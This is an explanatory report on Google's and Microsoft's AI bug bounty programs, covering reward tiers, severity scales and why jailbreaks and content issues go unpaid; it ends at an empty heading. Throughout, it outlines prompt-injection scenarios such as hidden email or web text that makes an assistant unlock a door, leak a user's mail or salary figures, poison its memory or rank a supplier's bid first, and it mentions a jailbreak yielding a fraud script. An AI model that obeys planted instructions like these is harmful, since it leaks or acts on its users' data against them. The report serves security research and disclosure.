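On 6 October 2025, Google moved AI flaws from the Abuse VRP to a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP). The new program raised the top reward to $20,000, or $30,000 for an outstanding report, and listed several kinds of attack that Google's 2023 criteria had not clearly covered. It still did not pay for jailbreaks, although Google had told researchers in March that it would focus on expanding the scope of its AI rewards that year.

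Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, security engineering managers at Google, announced the program on the company's site for bug hunters. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes them calling the previous arrangement "a huge success". But researchers had sometimes found its limits unclear, according to Génération-NT's *IA : un bug bounty de Google avec jusqu'à 30 000 $*.

Google counts a flaw as AI-related if interaction with an LLM or another generative AI system is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A flaw that lets someone steal a model by breaking into the server that stores it is presumably an ordinary security bug, since the break-in doesn't involve interacting with the model. Google also handles some AI flaws through other programs, such as Chrome's reward program, which has its own categories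 for problems in AI features.

### The eight kinds of attack

Google ranks rogue actions highest. These are attacks that make an AI product change a victim's account or data with a clear security impact. NDTV's *Google Is Offering Up To Rs 26 Lakh For Finding Bugs* gives Google's example, an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a smart door. The hidden calendar text that deletes a meeting also changes a victim's data, but a researcher would have to persuade Google that losing the meeting had a clear security impact.

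The next category, sensitive data exfiltration, covers leaks of personal or confidential information without the user's approval, such as an attack that summarizes a victim's emails and sends the summary to the attacker. The theft of Ana's salary figures, which fit none of the 2023 categories, clearly belongs here.

Phishing enablement has narrower conditions, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The attacker must insert HTML, the code browsers use to display a page, into a Google-branded site, where it must persist and reach other users. The page must not carry a warning about user-generated content, and the attack must be convincing. A fake sign-in form that an AI feature displayed on a Google page might qualify, but a phishing email that a user got Gemini to write would not, even if it fooled as many people.

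Model theft means extracting a proprietary model's parameters or details of its architecture, much as it did in 2023.

Context manipulation is persistent tampering with a victim's AI environment. Suppose hidden text in a shared document gets Ana's assistant to save a false note in its long-term memory, and the assistant then recommends a particular broker whenever she asks about savings. The only damage is the slanted answers. Google will therefore pay for some attacks whose harm lies in what the model writes, if the harm lasts and falls on someone other than the attacker. The job applicant who hides an instruction in his CV is harder to classify, because he corrupts one answer and may not change anything that persists.

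An access control bypass lets an attacker extract data that the product should have withheld. Sensitive data has its own, better-paid category, so this one presumably covers less sensitive material. Cross-user denial of service persistently prevents another person from using a product. An email that makes the recipient's assistant fail whenever it opens the inbox could count, but a prompt that crashes only the researcher's own chat would not.

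Unauthorized product use means enabling features on Google's servers without permission. For example, a user might earn a reward for persuading an assistant to enable a subscribers-only feature on his own free account. Only Google would be harmed, so payment does not generally require harm to another user. Google's 2023 criteria, however, excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that the content appears in the user's own session.

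Infosecurity Magazine describes Google's list as open-ended, so an attack outside its eight categories may still qualify. One example could be a phisher getting a mail filter to classify his message as legitimate. Google's 2023 criteria expressly covered decisions that directly affect a victim, but none of the eight categories clearly covers them.

### Three tiers and two payouts

The reward also depends on the product. Google's flagship tier includes AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive, Meet and Calendar. The standard tier includes AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models, the coding agent Jules, and less central Workspace applications such as the research assistant NotebookLM. Most other AI features in Google products fall into a third tier. SecurityWeek and NDTV give these maximum base rewards for the two highest-paying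 categories:

| Attack | Flagship | Standard | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | $20,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 |

Phishing enablement, model theft and context manipulation each pay up to $5,000, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. That is a third of what a researcher can earn for getting Gemini to leak one person's email. Access control bypasses pay less, and NDTV reports $500 for denial of service.

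Google applies the same multipliers for report quality as in its other programs. Suppose a researcher hides an instruction in an email, and Gemini follows it and unlocks the recipient's front door. This is a rogue action in a flagship product, so the base reward is up to $20,000. The 50% bonus for a root-cause analysis and a proposed fix would raise a $20,000 reward to $30,000, the maximum Google advertised.

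For the theft of Ana's salary figures through Gmail, the same calculation gives $15,000 × 1.5 = $22,500. NDTV instead describes the extra money as a $10,000 bonus for exceptional quality or novelty, which would bring this payout to $25,000. A multiplier seems more likely because a fixed bonus of that size would triple the reward for a $5,000 flaw.

Both payouts are well above the $13,337 maximum in the old abuse rules. The deleted meeting was worth $1,337 under the old table at medium impact and probability. Under the new program, it could earn up to $20,000 as a rogue action in Calendar, although a single lost meeting is unlikely to earn that much.

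### One table and one panel

Before October 2025, a researcher's reward could depend on whether Google treated a report as an abuse risk or a security vulnerability. AI flaws often have features of both. For example, an attack on an assistant that reads email and follows instructions resembles the misuse of a feature, because the assistant is working as designed. If the attack steals someone's private files, it also breaches the boundary between two accounts, as an ordinary security bug does.

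Google merged the abuse and security reward tables for AI issues and gave all the decisions to a single panel. According to SecurityWeek, the company promised that the panel would "issue the highest reward possible across the abuse and security tables". A researcher who reported the theft of a user's data would therefore no longer receive less money because the report had been classified as abuse.

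The merger also changed the basis for rewards. The abuse table had combined an attack's impact with its probability, which staff had to estimate. The new table starts with what the attack achieves and which product it affects. Staff can more easily tell whether data left Gmail than predict how many criminals will try the same attack, so researchers can better estimate the reward before starting work.

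Google requires researchers to verify their own reports and to demonstrate a clear threat in plain language. A screenshot of an assistant following a hidden instruction would therefore not be enough unless the researcher also showed what an attacker would gain from it.

### Which prompt injections Google excluded

The AI VRP does not cover direct prompt injection, jailbreaks or alignment issues. An alignment issue occurs when a model does not behave as its developer intends, such as when a chatbot flatters users by agreeing with their mistakes. Google treats all three as content-related issues, along with hallucinations, hate speech, misinformation and copyright infringement.

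SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine wrongly reported that "prompt injections" were out of scope, when the program excludes only direct ones. Their wording would rule out Google's own example of the unlocked door. Kotheimer and Di Bartolo confirmed in 2026 that the program covers data exfiltration and rogue actions caused by indirect prompt injection.

The news site OODA Loop made the opposite mistake, reporting in a summary that Google was offering up to $30,000 for prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. SecurityWeek's error might have led researchers to withhold one of the flaws Google most wanted reported, and OODA Loop's might have led them to spend weeks on a jailbreak that would earn nothing.

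Google's exclusion of "direct prompt injection" makes most sense if it applies to typed prompts that produce only unwanted content, and not to those that cause a breach. An attacker may well enable a paid feature without permission, or get a model to reveal its weights, by typing instructions into his own chat, and both results are on Google's list of flaws it pays for.

On that reading, a prompt's effect matters more than who typed it. This helps to explain most of the table, but it also makes the treatment of jailbreaks look less like the result of a general rule about victims. Google might pay someone for showing how to get a subscribers-only feature for free, which costs it some subscription revenue. It would pay nothing for a jailbreak that produced new and dangerous instructions, even though these could injure people who have never used Gemini.

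### Long-term work and timely rewards

In 2025, Google also gave a new reason for the exclusion. In its first-year review, it had argued that jailbreaks were hard to assess, hard to tell apart and perhaps impossible to eliminate. Parsons and Bennett now argued that a reward program was not the "right format" for content issues. A bounty offers individual researchers timely and valuable rewards for reporting security and abuse flaws. They argued that content issues instead need long-term work by people from several disciplines, who look for trends across many reports.

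In a separate post the same day, Google said its feedback tools record the technical details that safety teams need for this work, which the post calls "long-term, model-wide safety training".

The argument works well for ordinary complaints about content. Suppose that 5,000 people report that Gemini gives the wrong dose for a common painkiller. Google can learn how widespread the problem is from the number of complaints, and may learn what kinds of question cause it from the differences between them. No single complaint is worth much. Paying only the first person would be arbitrary, and paying all 5,000 would encourage people to look for wrong answers for the money.

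A reusable jailbreak is different because Google's staff can produce whatever data they need themselves. If one researcher finds a prompt that defeats Gemini's guardrails on many subjects, staff can try it on hundreds of questions instead of waiting for a trend to emerge from users' complaints.

The slowness of repairs is a weaker objection to rewarding jailbreaks than it seems, because Google could pay a researcher once its panel accepted a report, long before engineers finished retraining the model. Google also pays for indirect prompt injections, even though blocking a particular attack leaves the underlying weakness in the model.

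Slow repairs lead to duplicate reports. If a weakness stays open for six months, other researchers may keep finding it and reporting it in good faith. Only the first to report it would be paid, and staff would have to explain this to each of the others. An ordinary bug that engineers fix within a week draws fewer duplicates. This is another argument for limited contests like those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

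The need for metadata doesn't justify withholding payment either. Google's staff also need to know the model version to reproduce a rogue action. A researcher could file the conversation through the feedback tool and give its reference number in a bounty report, if Google set up a way to link the two.

Google says it pays for security reports because rewards encourage people to report flaws to the company, and that reasoning also applies to jailbreaks. Someone who sees an insulting answer may need only a convenient button to report it, but someone who has spent two weeks developing a reliable jailbreak has more to gain by publishing it for attention or by looking for similar weaknesses in the models of a company that pays. Because Google relies on free feedback, it may get many reports of common failures but few of the ones that take skill to find.

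The research that Google had promised to fund might eventually have answered some of its earlier objections, but better measurement would not remove its new objection to the format. The change in reasons suggests that by October 2025 Google no longer saw the exclusion as a problem that further research might solve.

### How much Google has paid

When it launched the program, Google put its total rewards for AI-related issues at over $430,000. Its review of 2025 and the press reports on it added several more figures, which overlap and partly conflict:

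| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Over $55,000 | AI reports up to early 2025, apart from a live event |
| Over $87,000 | That live event |
| Over $400,000 | A live AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 |
| Over $430,000 | AI-related rewards up to 6 October 2025 |
| $350,000 or $390,000 | The AI VRP after its launch in October 2025 |
| $890,000 | All AI-related rewards, either in 2025 or since 2023 |

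TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports $350,000 for the new AI VRP and $890,000 in total AI-related payouts. heise online's *Google*, a report on the same review, gives $390,000 for the new program and says the $890,000 was for 2025 alone. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes the whole $890,000 to the AI VRP.

SecurityWeek's version is the least likely because the Tokyo event took place six months before the AI VRP existed, so its $400,000 can't be part of what the new program paid. Adding that $400,000 to TechRadar's $350,000 gives $750,000. If the $890,000 covers 2025 alone, that leaves about $140,000 for other AI reports that year, or about $100,000 with heise's figure. Both amounts are plausible, especially since Google held another live event in Mexico City that October that covered AI among other subjects.

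The calendar-year reading is better, because a total since 2023 is harder to reconcile with the $430,000 that Google announced at the launch. Adding the new program's $350,000 brings that to only $780,000, or $820,000 with heise's figure. The separate amounts of $55,000, $87,000, $400,000 and $350,000 add up to $892,000, but their apparent match with the total is probably a coincidence, because that sum would leave nothing for ordinary AI reports between March and October 2025.

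The $430,000 figure is puzzling because the first three amounts in the table already add up to $542,000, all for work done before October. If Google included the Tokyo event in that figure, only about $30,000 remains for everything else, which is less than it had reported for ordinary AI reports in March. Google most likely left out some or all of the money from live events, but it did not explain how it had counted.

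Payments for AI flaws grew quickly, whichever total is right. At the Tokyo event, Google paid roughly $5,700 for each of about 70 reports, compared with $360 per report received in the first year of its AI bounties. The comparison favors the event because Google invites the researchers and can choose people with a good record. The new program also paid nearly as much in its first few months as Google had reported for the previous two years.

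AI still accounted for a small part of Google's bounties. The company paid $17.1 million across all its programs in 2025, so $890,000 for AI would be about 5% of the total. Researchers earned more than $3.7 million for flaws in Chrome and more than $3.5 million for flaws in Google's cloud services.

### AI-written reports and the 2026 disclosure rule

AI has also changed the reports that Google receives about its other software. In 2025, 62 of the 192 reports to its open-source bounty program earned a reward. Google froze product vulnerability reports to that program on 1 October 2026 in response to a flood of invalid automated submissions, and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Markovic notes that Google may still accept some of these reports through its Cloud program. Researchers can still report weaknesses in the software supply chain, such as a compromised component, according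 to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*.

In May 2026, Google revised its Android and Chrome rewards to favor flaws that automated tools struggle to find, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026). The AI VRP kept its focus, and Kotheimer and Di Bartolo still put data exfiltration and rogue actions first in their account of it that summer.

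Google will automatically publish reports that researchers submit on or after 1 December 2026 and that earn at least $10,000 from the Google & Alphabet VRP. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and at least seven days after telling the researcher about the reward. Researchers can remain anonymous and propose edits. The rule excludes reports from special events and grants, which may involve unreleased products.

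The rule probably does not cover the AI VRP, because Google names only the Google & Alphabet VRP in it, which is the company's original program for its websites. Google's overview of its reward programs describes that program as one of several, each with its own scope. Google also had separate rules for the Abuse VRP when that program handled AI reports, and the AI VRP has its own rules today. Google could still extend the policy, since it described the change as the first of a series.

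Even if it did, few kinds of AI report would reach the $10,000 threshold. Reports of rogue actions and sensitive data exfiltration could, but a context manipulation report with a 50% bonus would earn at most $7,500. Successful reports from an event like the one in Tokyo would stay private whatever they earned. Google would never publish a jailbreak report under this rule, because it publishes only reports it has paid for.

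## Microsoft's severity scale for AI vulnerabilities

Microsoft rates the severity of a reported AI flaw on a published scale, which it informally calls its "bug bar", whereas Google compares the report with a list of attacks it pays for. Microsoft's Copilot bounties pay only if the rating is high enough. Harmful content has no severity on the AI version of the scale, so a jailbreak can't get the rating required for a reward.

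### What a bug bar does

Microsoft research manager Andrew Paverd said in *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, that a clear definition of bugs is the "critical first ingredient" of any bounty program. A bug bar gives outside researchers and the company's engineers the same terms for what a flaw is, what it affects and how serious it is.

Microsoft's scale for Windows shows how such ratings work in ordinary software. A flaw that lets a remote attacker run code on someone's PC is generally rated Critical. The rating drops to Important if the victim has to take extensive action, such as typing a web address or clicking through a warning. Attacks that need this much help from the victim spread more slowly than a worm, which copies itself from machine to machine.

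Microsoft began adapting its bug bar to machine learning well before Copilot. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement that described threats such as poisoned training data but did not rate their severity. Its closest equivalent to a jailbreak is "neural net reprogramming", which means using a crafted query to make a system do a task its creator never intended. Their example is a poorly protected facial recognition service that outsiders incorporate into a deepfake generator. They labeled this "an abuse/account takedown scenario", which suggests Microsoft would respond by shutting down the abuser's account rather than repairing the model.

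### The three categories of August 2023

Microsoft announced a severity scale for AI on 8 August 2023, two months before it launched its AI bounty. Paverd's blog post, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), explained the reasoning behind the scale's three new categories.

Inference manipulation means changing a model's response to a particular request without changing the model itself. It included "command injection", Microsoft's term at the time for inserting instructions that make a model depart from its intended behavior. Microsoft chose this term over "prompt injection" because being able to put text into a prompt is not in itself a vulnerability. An instruction counted if it substantially changed the model's behavior, for example by making it perform a completely different task, but irrelevant text did not. The term also covered instructions in other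 forms, such as a specially crafted image.

The same category included input perturbation, Microsoft's name for adversarial perturbation. The altered input had to cause errors consistently and have a demonstrable security impact.

Model manipulation covered attacks during training, either on the training data or on the model's design, code and settings. Researchers had to show that the attack affected the finished model. A backdoor, for instance, had to survive training and respond to its trigger afterwards.

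Inferential information disclosure means using a model's answers to work out something about its training data, its weights or another user's input. Reconstructing the weights by questioning the model is one example, whereas downloading them from a badly configured storage account is an ordinary information leak, which Microsoft's existing scale already covered.

For both kinds of manipulation, Microsoft added a rule that excluded most jailbreaks. Attacks that affected only the attacker were out of scope, and Microsoft gave the example of a manipulated response shown only to the attacker. Severity was higher if other people saw the response or were affected by a decision based on it. Microsoft still wanted reports of attacker-only cases, but through the product's feedback channels, like other bugs unrelated to security.

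A jailbreak easily meets the requirement for a substantial change in behavior, but it fails the attacker-only rule because normally only the jailbreaker sees the answer. Like Google's exclusion of content in the user's own session, this rule leaves out people harmed outside the chat, such as the targets of the red team's talking scammer.

### Zero clicks or one

The scale now uses the term "prompt injection" and rates it by what the attacker achieves. Microsoft rates an injection Critical if it steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf without any interaction from the victim, and Important if the victim has to interact, even with a single click. For an injection that only influences the model's output, Microsoft enters "Content-related issue" instead of a severity rating.

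A click matters more on the AI scale than on the Windows scale, where following a link in an email doesn't count as extensive interaction. An attack that runs code on a PC after one such click can still be Critical, while a prompt injection that needs the same click is only Important. That seems harsh on researchers, since people often click links in emails. But a zero-click attack on an assistant that reads incoming mail could affect many people, none of whom would have a chance to notice something odd and stop.

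Microsoft doesn't always follow these ratings. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, that let an attacker obtain confidential information. Microsoft rated it Critical, even though the attack required user interaction and the flaw scored only 5.3, or medium, on CVSS, the industry's standard 10-point scale. Microsoft also rated a 2026 flaw Critical that let an attacker steal data from a victim's email after one click on a link, according to SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*.

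One explanation is that Microsoft treats the ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. Another is that Microsoft may have relied on its scale for online services in these two cases. In *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* (2025), Microsoft added that scale to the AI scale for rating flaws in the consumer version of Copilot, and it uses both for the workplace version too. The online services scale rates missing access controls that expose another customer's sensitive data as Critical, and it has no general reduction for attacks that require a click. Either way, a one-click theft won't necessarily be rated Important.

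### How the data determines the rating

For inferential disclosure, severity depends on the sensitivity of the information. The AI scale uses the data classes from the online services scale. Disclosing, altering or destroying Highly Confidential data would cause significant harm to the business or its shareholders, partners or customers. For Confidential data, the harm would be moderate. General data is business information not meant for the public, and Public data is meant for anyone.

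| What the attacker works out | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| An entire training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A sensitive property of the whole training set | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
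| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |

Suppose Microsoft trained a model on confidential hospital records. If an attacker who already had a patient's record used the model's answers to confirm that it was in the training data, Microsoft would rate the vulnerability Moderate. If the attacker had only part of the record and used the answers to infer the patient's diagnosis, the rating would be Important. These ratings apply only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident in the result, since a model may make up a plausible diagnosis.

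Only model theft can be rated Critical. Microsoft's example is an attacker building a working copy of a model from its answers alone. Google's 2023 criteria excluded this kind of attack. Copying a confidential model also ranks above reconstructing a confidential record about a person, so the scale takes into account harm to the company's own assets as well as harm to users.

### What Microsoft removed

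When Microsoft changed "command injection" to "prompt injection", it also narrowed the definition. In 2023, the main test was how far the model had departed from its intended behavior. The new definition requires unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact", which in practice means data theft or a privileged action. Microsoft had made this change by September 2025. It had dropped the model manipulation category by then, and an earlier version of the scale included both that category and the new wording.

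That version rated poisoning as Critical if the model's output was shown directly to other users or used to make decisions that affected them, and as Low if only the attacker was affected. Poisoning a model with flattering articles about a politician could therefore have received the highest rating, even though the only damage was a slanted answer. Google's 2023 criteria excluded the same attack.

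On 16 September 2025, Microsoft removed model manipulation from its table of Copilot rewards. The revision history of the *Copilot Bounty Program* describes this as a change to match the AI scale. Researchers no longer have a published rating to rely on for poisoning attacks, though Microsoft may still rate one because it reserves the right to classify flaws that the scale doesn't cover. An older category, tampering, covers direct changes to a model's stored weights.

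Together, these changes removed the two published routes by which misleading output shown to other people could receive a severity rating. The 2023 rules excluded bad content if only the attacker saw it. The later rules treat an injection that only influences output as a content issue, even if the attacker uses it against someone else. Google's 2025 program, by contrast, pays for persistent tampering with a victim's AI environment.

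Microsoft also reversed its position on system prompts. In August 2023, it listed "prompt extraction" as a type of vulnerability, with a severity that depended on the sensitivity of the prompt. When the AI bounty opened that October, researchers could earn a reward for revealing Bing's internal prompts, according to BetaNews's *Security researchers can pocket financial rewards in the new Microsoft AI Bounty* (2023). Help Net Security's *Microsoft announces AI bug bounty program* also lists this type of finding, and notes that prompt injections whose results only the attacker could see were already ineligible.

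By September 2025, the scale listed prompt extraction as "Not in scope", whatever the prompt contained. Microsoft now states that it does not consider prompt extraction a vulnerability, and the Copilot bounty excludes attacks that aim to leak any part of a system prompt.

This is stricter than Google's 2023 rule, which allowed a reward if the prompt contained sensitive information. If a Microsoft assistant revealed a system prompt containing a database password, the extraction alone would earn nothing. A researcher would have a better case if the password exposed customer records, because the report could then be about access to those records. A reasonable argument for this approach is that developers shouldn't put secrets in a model's instructions, since the model can't reliably keep them secret. But it gives researchers less reason to report an exposed password before someone else uses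 it.

### Content without a severity

Microsoft has since added content issues to the document that contains the scale. The document lists each kind as in or out of scope for investigation but gives none a severity. Microsoft can therefore investigate a report and improve a model or filter as a result, without the report qualifying for a bounty.

The rating matters because the Copilot bounty pays only for Critical, Important or Moderate flaws, and the Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty only for Critical or Important ones. Content issues don't rank as Low or higher. A researcher whose data theft report is rated Low can argue that the data was more sensitive than Microsoft thought, but a jailbreaker can't get a higher rating by showing that the model gave more dangerous instructions, because the scale has no higher rating for them. The jailbreaker would have to show a different kind of impact, such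 as access to another user's files.

Since 20 October 2026, Microsoft has assessed reports as Complete or Not Complete, depending on whether they contain all the required information and evidence, and Complete reports can earn higher bounties (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft judges severity separately, so even a Complete report of a jailbreak gets no severity rating.

The Copilot bounty's rules also exclude content issues by name, so the missing severity isn't the only barrier to payment. It doesn't explain why Microsoft decided against paying either, because the company could have rated content by its likely harm. Its classes of data already depend on estimates of harm to the business and its customers.

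In July 2024, Paverd said that the bug bar focused on security issues "at the moment" and that Microsoft planned to think more broadly. Microsoft later did so by classifying content for investigation, but it did not give content the ratings that its bounties require.

### Rating four reports

Suppose Microsoft receives a report of a prompt injection that steals Ana's salary figures by email. The attack has a security impact because the attacker obtains another user's data. Ana asks for a summary of her mail but doesn't click on anything. If Microsoft regards her request as ordinary use of the assistant, the attack is zero-click and Critical. If she had to click a link in the summary, the scale would indicate Important, though Microsoft might still choose Critical.

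Another researcher persuades Copilot to write a telephone script for defrauding pensioners. He types the prompt in his own chat, gets no one else's data, and does not make Copilot act with another user's privileges. Because he has only influenced Copilot's output, Microsoft would treat this as a content issue and give it no severity rating, even if the prompt worked every time and the script was unusually convincing.

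In the third report, a supplier hides a line in a bid telling any AI assistant to rank that bid first. A buyer asks her assistant to compare three bids, gets a biased ranking and chooses that supplier. This was probably in scope under the 2023 rules, because the instruction distorted a response that another person saw and used to make a decision. It is a content issue under the current scale, because no data has left the buyer's account and the assistant has taken no action for her. If the hidden line instead made the assistant approve the purchase through her account, that would be a privileged action, rated Critical if the assistant acted without her involvement and Important if she had to click to confirm.

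The fourth researcher uses two accounts of her own. From one, she asks the assistant about a merger plan with an invented code name. From the other, she gets the assistant to repeat part of that question. This is input extraction because she obtained the text through the model's answers, without breaking into a database. The invented name helps show that the text came from the first account, because the model is unlikely to invent the same name by chance.

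Her merger plan is fictional, but that shouldn't lower the rating, because severity on the online services scale depends on the data an attacker could access, and other people may ask the assistant about real mergers. If Microsoft classifies such questions as Confidential, the flaw is Important. If the method can recover only text users copied from public web pages, the flaw is Low, and neither Copilot bounty would normally pay for it.

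## Microsoft's Copilot bounties, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft began paying for AI flaws on 12 October 2023, two weeks before Google published its criteria. Microsoft announced the bounty at BlueHat, its security conference, after testing the idea in an AI security challenge for invited researchers. It covered the AI features of the Bing search engine, including Bing Chat, the chatbot that preceded Copilot. ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000* lists rewards of $2,000 to $15,000 for flaws Microsoft rated Critical or Important.

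ITPro's examples of eligible flaws include gaining access to chat histories and bypassing Bing Chat's restrictions on behavior or session length, which sounds much like a jailbreak. But Microsoft already excluded prompt injections whose results only the attacker could see, so a researcher who got the chatbot to break its rules in their own chat would probably have earned nothing. In November 2024, Microsoft removed the program's list of in-scope vulnerabilities and referred researchers to its severity scale instead.

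### What the revisions changed

Microsoft moved the bounty from Bing to the consumer version of Copilot in 2024. It has revised the bounty 16 times since the launch. Most of the revisions changed product names, links or instructions, but a few changed what researchers could earn.

Microsoft raised the awards in November 2024, and by February 2025 the maximum was $30,000, twice the original figure. In January 2025 it increased the number of eligible flaw types from three to 14, according to Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities*. The original three were specific to AI: inference manipulation, model manipulation and inferential information disclosure. Most of the new ones were ordinary software flaws, such as deserialization of untrusted data, in which a program rebuilds an object from data an attacker has supplied and may run the attacker's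 code.

In February 2025, Microsoft began paying for Moderate flaws, which had previously earned nothing, as eWeek confirms. Microsoft set the maximum at $5,000 and said that even moderate flaws could have significant implications for Copilot's security. The change had little effect on rewards for prompt injection, because the AI severity scale rates an injection as Critical, Important or a content issue, never Moderate. It had more effect on rewards for attacks on training data, since someone who used Copilot's answers to confirm that the data included a particular confidential record could now earn up to $1,000.

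In February 2025, Techzine listed model manipulation among the best-paid types of flaw, but Microsoft removed it from the award table that September. Microsoft now pays less for the other two original types than it did at launch. In 2023, according to ITPro, a high-quality report of a Critical flaw in any of the three types earned the top reward of $15,000. A Critical inference manipulation flaw now earns at most $8,000, although the program's overall maximum has doubled. Microsoft may have cut these awards when it revised the table in May 2025, but its revision history gives no amounts.

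### How Microsoft sets an award

The award depends on the type of flaw, its severity and the completeness of the report. These are the current amounts for some of the 14 types when the report is complete:

| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
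| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Inferential information disclosure | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Microsoft pays nothing for low-severity flaws. At the same severity, it pays almost four times as much for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on its servers as for one that lets an attacker manipulate a model's response.

Suppose Ben uses Copilot at home and asks it to summarize a web page. Hidden text on the page makes Copilot display a link, and when Ben clicks it, part of his chat history goes to an attacker. If Microsoft rates this one-click leak Important, a complete report is worth up to $4,000 as inference manipulation or $6,000 as information disclosure. Microsoft pays only the highest award for which a report qualifies, so the researcher who reported it would get $6,000. If she could show that a missing permission check caused the leak, she might argue that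 it was improper access control, worth $10,000.

If Copilot instead sends the chat history through an image link that loads automatically, the attack needs no click and Microsoft rates it Critical. The two possible awards double to $8,000 and $12,000, and the researcher gets the higher one. Google offers up to $15,000 for a comparable leak from Gemini, before any bonus for report quality. Microsoft can also pay more than the amounts in its table, but doesn't promise to.

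Until 20 October 2026, Microsoft rated reports as high, medium or low quality. Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* explains the difference. A low-quality report contained enough to reproduce the flaw but no reliable proof of concept. A medium-quality report had a reliable proof of concept with no unnecessary steps, and a high-quality one added a detailed and correct analysis. The new system has only two levels, Complete and Not Complete, and a Not Complete report earns a tenth of the full award. Comparing the current amounts with those on Microsoft's page from May 2026 shows the effect on a report of Ben's zero-click leak:

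| What the researcher submits | Before 20 October 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable proof of concept and detailed analysis | $12,000 | $12,000, if nothing else is missing |
| Reliable proof of concept without detailed analysis | $8,000 | $1,200 |
| Enough to reproduce the leak, but not reliably | $4,000 | $1,200 |

The maximum award is unchanged, but a researcher who finds a serious flaw and can't explain it well now loses most of the money. The program's lowest award also fell, from $250 to $100.

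Microsoft said its staff can assess flaws faster when reports are complete because they spend less time asking for missing information. It bases its decision on the initial submission, so details added later may not raise the award. The required details include the conditions an attacker needs, what the attack could achieve, and the root cause as far as the researcher can determine it.

These requirements are harder to meet for an AI flaw than for an ordinary one. In Microsoft's example of a high-quality report, the researcher James Forshaw describes a faulty check in the Windows 10 kernel in enough detail to sketch the code, then explains how to get around it. Someone studying Copilot can't inspect the model that way and may only be able to say that it treated a web page as an instruction. Microsoft allows for this by asking for the root cause only "to the extent possible".

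A reliable proof of concept is also hard to produce when the same prompt works in one chat and fails in the next. Microsoft reduces this problem by asking researchers for the conversation ID, which they get by typing "/id" into Copilot. Staff can then examine the chat in which the attack worked, even if they can't immediately repeat the attack.

### What the consumer bounty excludes

Microsoft excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. This rules out ordinary jailbreaks, but it also excludes more than Google's rules do. If a user got Copilot to enable a paid feature on his own account, Microsoft could reject the report because no other user was affected, though he might still argue that the real flaw was improper access control. Google lists this attack among those it pays for.

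Content issues and attempts to reveal the system prompt are also ineligible. Researchers can report harmful output through the same portal as security flaws, but this bounty doesn't pay for it.

Another exclusion concerns made-up output that researchers can easily mistake for evidence that code has run. If a researcher tells Copilot to list the files on its server and it prints a convincing list that includes a password file, they may think they have found a code injection flaw worth $30,000, when the model has only invented text that looks like the result of such a command. One test would be to ask for the cryptographic hash of a long random string, which a computer can easily calculate but a model is very unlikely to guess. Even a correct answer wouldn't prove a vulnerability, because an AI product may deliberately let users run code in an isolated environment.

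Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. This is sensible if only OpenAI can retrain the model, but it is unclear where one company's responsibility ends and the other's begins. Ben's leak depends on the model following instructions from a web page and on Copilot loading an image from an attacker's server. Microsoft can fix the image loading without OpenAI's help, so a report that focuses on that step should have a better chance than one that describes the attack as a weakness in the model.

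Microsoft also has a more general exclusion that could matter just as much. It says it may not pay for patterns or categories of vulnerability for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". All prompt injection could fit that description, since Microsoft is still looking for better defenses against it. The awards for inference manipulation would make little sense if Microsoft applied the exclusion so broadly, but researchers can't tell from the rules which narrower patterns it has in mind. A researcher could report a new way to steal data and only then learn that Microsoft was already working on a general defense.

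### "In scope by default"

In December 2025, Microsoft extended its bounties to products and code that no individual program covered. In *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), Tom Gallagher, MSRC's vice president of engineering, announced that any critical vulnerability with a direct and demonstrable impact on Microsoft's online services would be eligible for an award, whether the faulty code belongs to Microsoft, another company or an open-source project. New services are in scope as soon as Microsoft releases them.

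The policy, which Gallagher called "In Scope by Default", doesn't bring in jailbreaks. It covers more products and code but no new kinds of flaw, and content issues have no severity rating, so they can't count as critical. Gallagher pointed out that attackers don't limit themselves to particular products or care who owns the code they exploit. His argument could reasonably extend to jailbreaks, because a criminal who wants a chatbot to run telephone scams also doesn't care whether Microsoft classifies the jailbreak as a security flaw or a content issue.

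The policy also makes the referral to OpenAI harder to interpret. The consumer bounty now covers third-party components in Copilot, and Gallagher promised that Microsoft would do whatever it took to fix flaws in other companies' code. Yet on the page, Microsoft still refers flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. The two rules are compatible if Microsoft pays when a model flaw leads to a breach of a Copilot user's data, and refers the report to OpenAI when the flaw affects only the model.

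### Microsoft 365 Copilot

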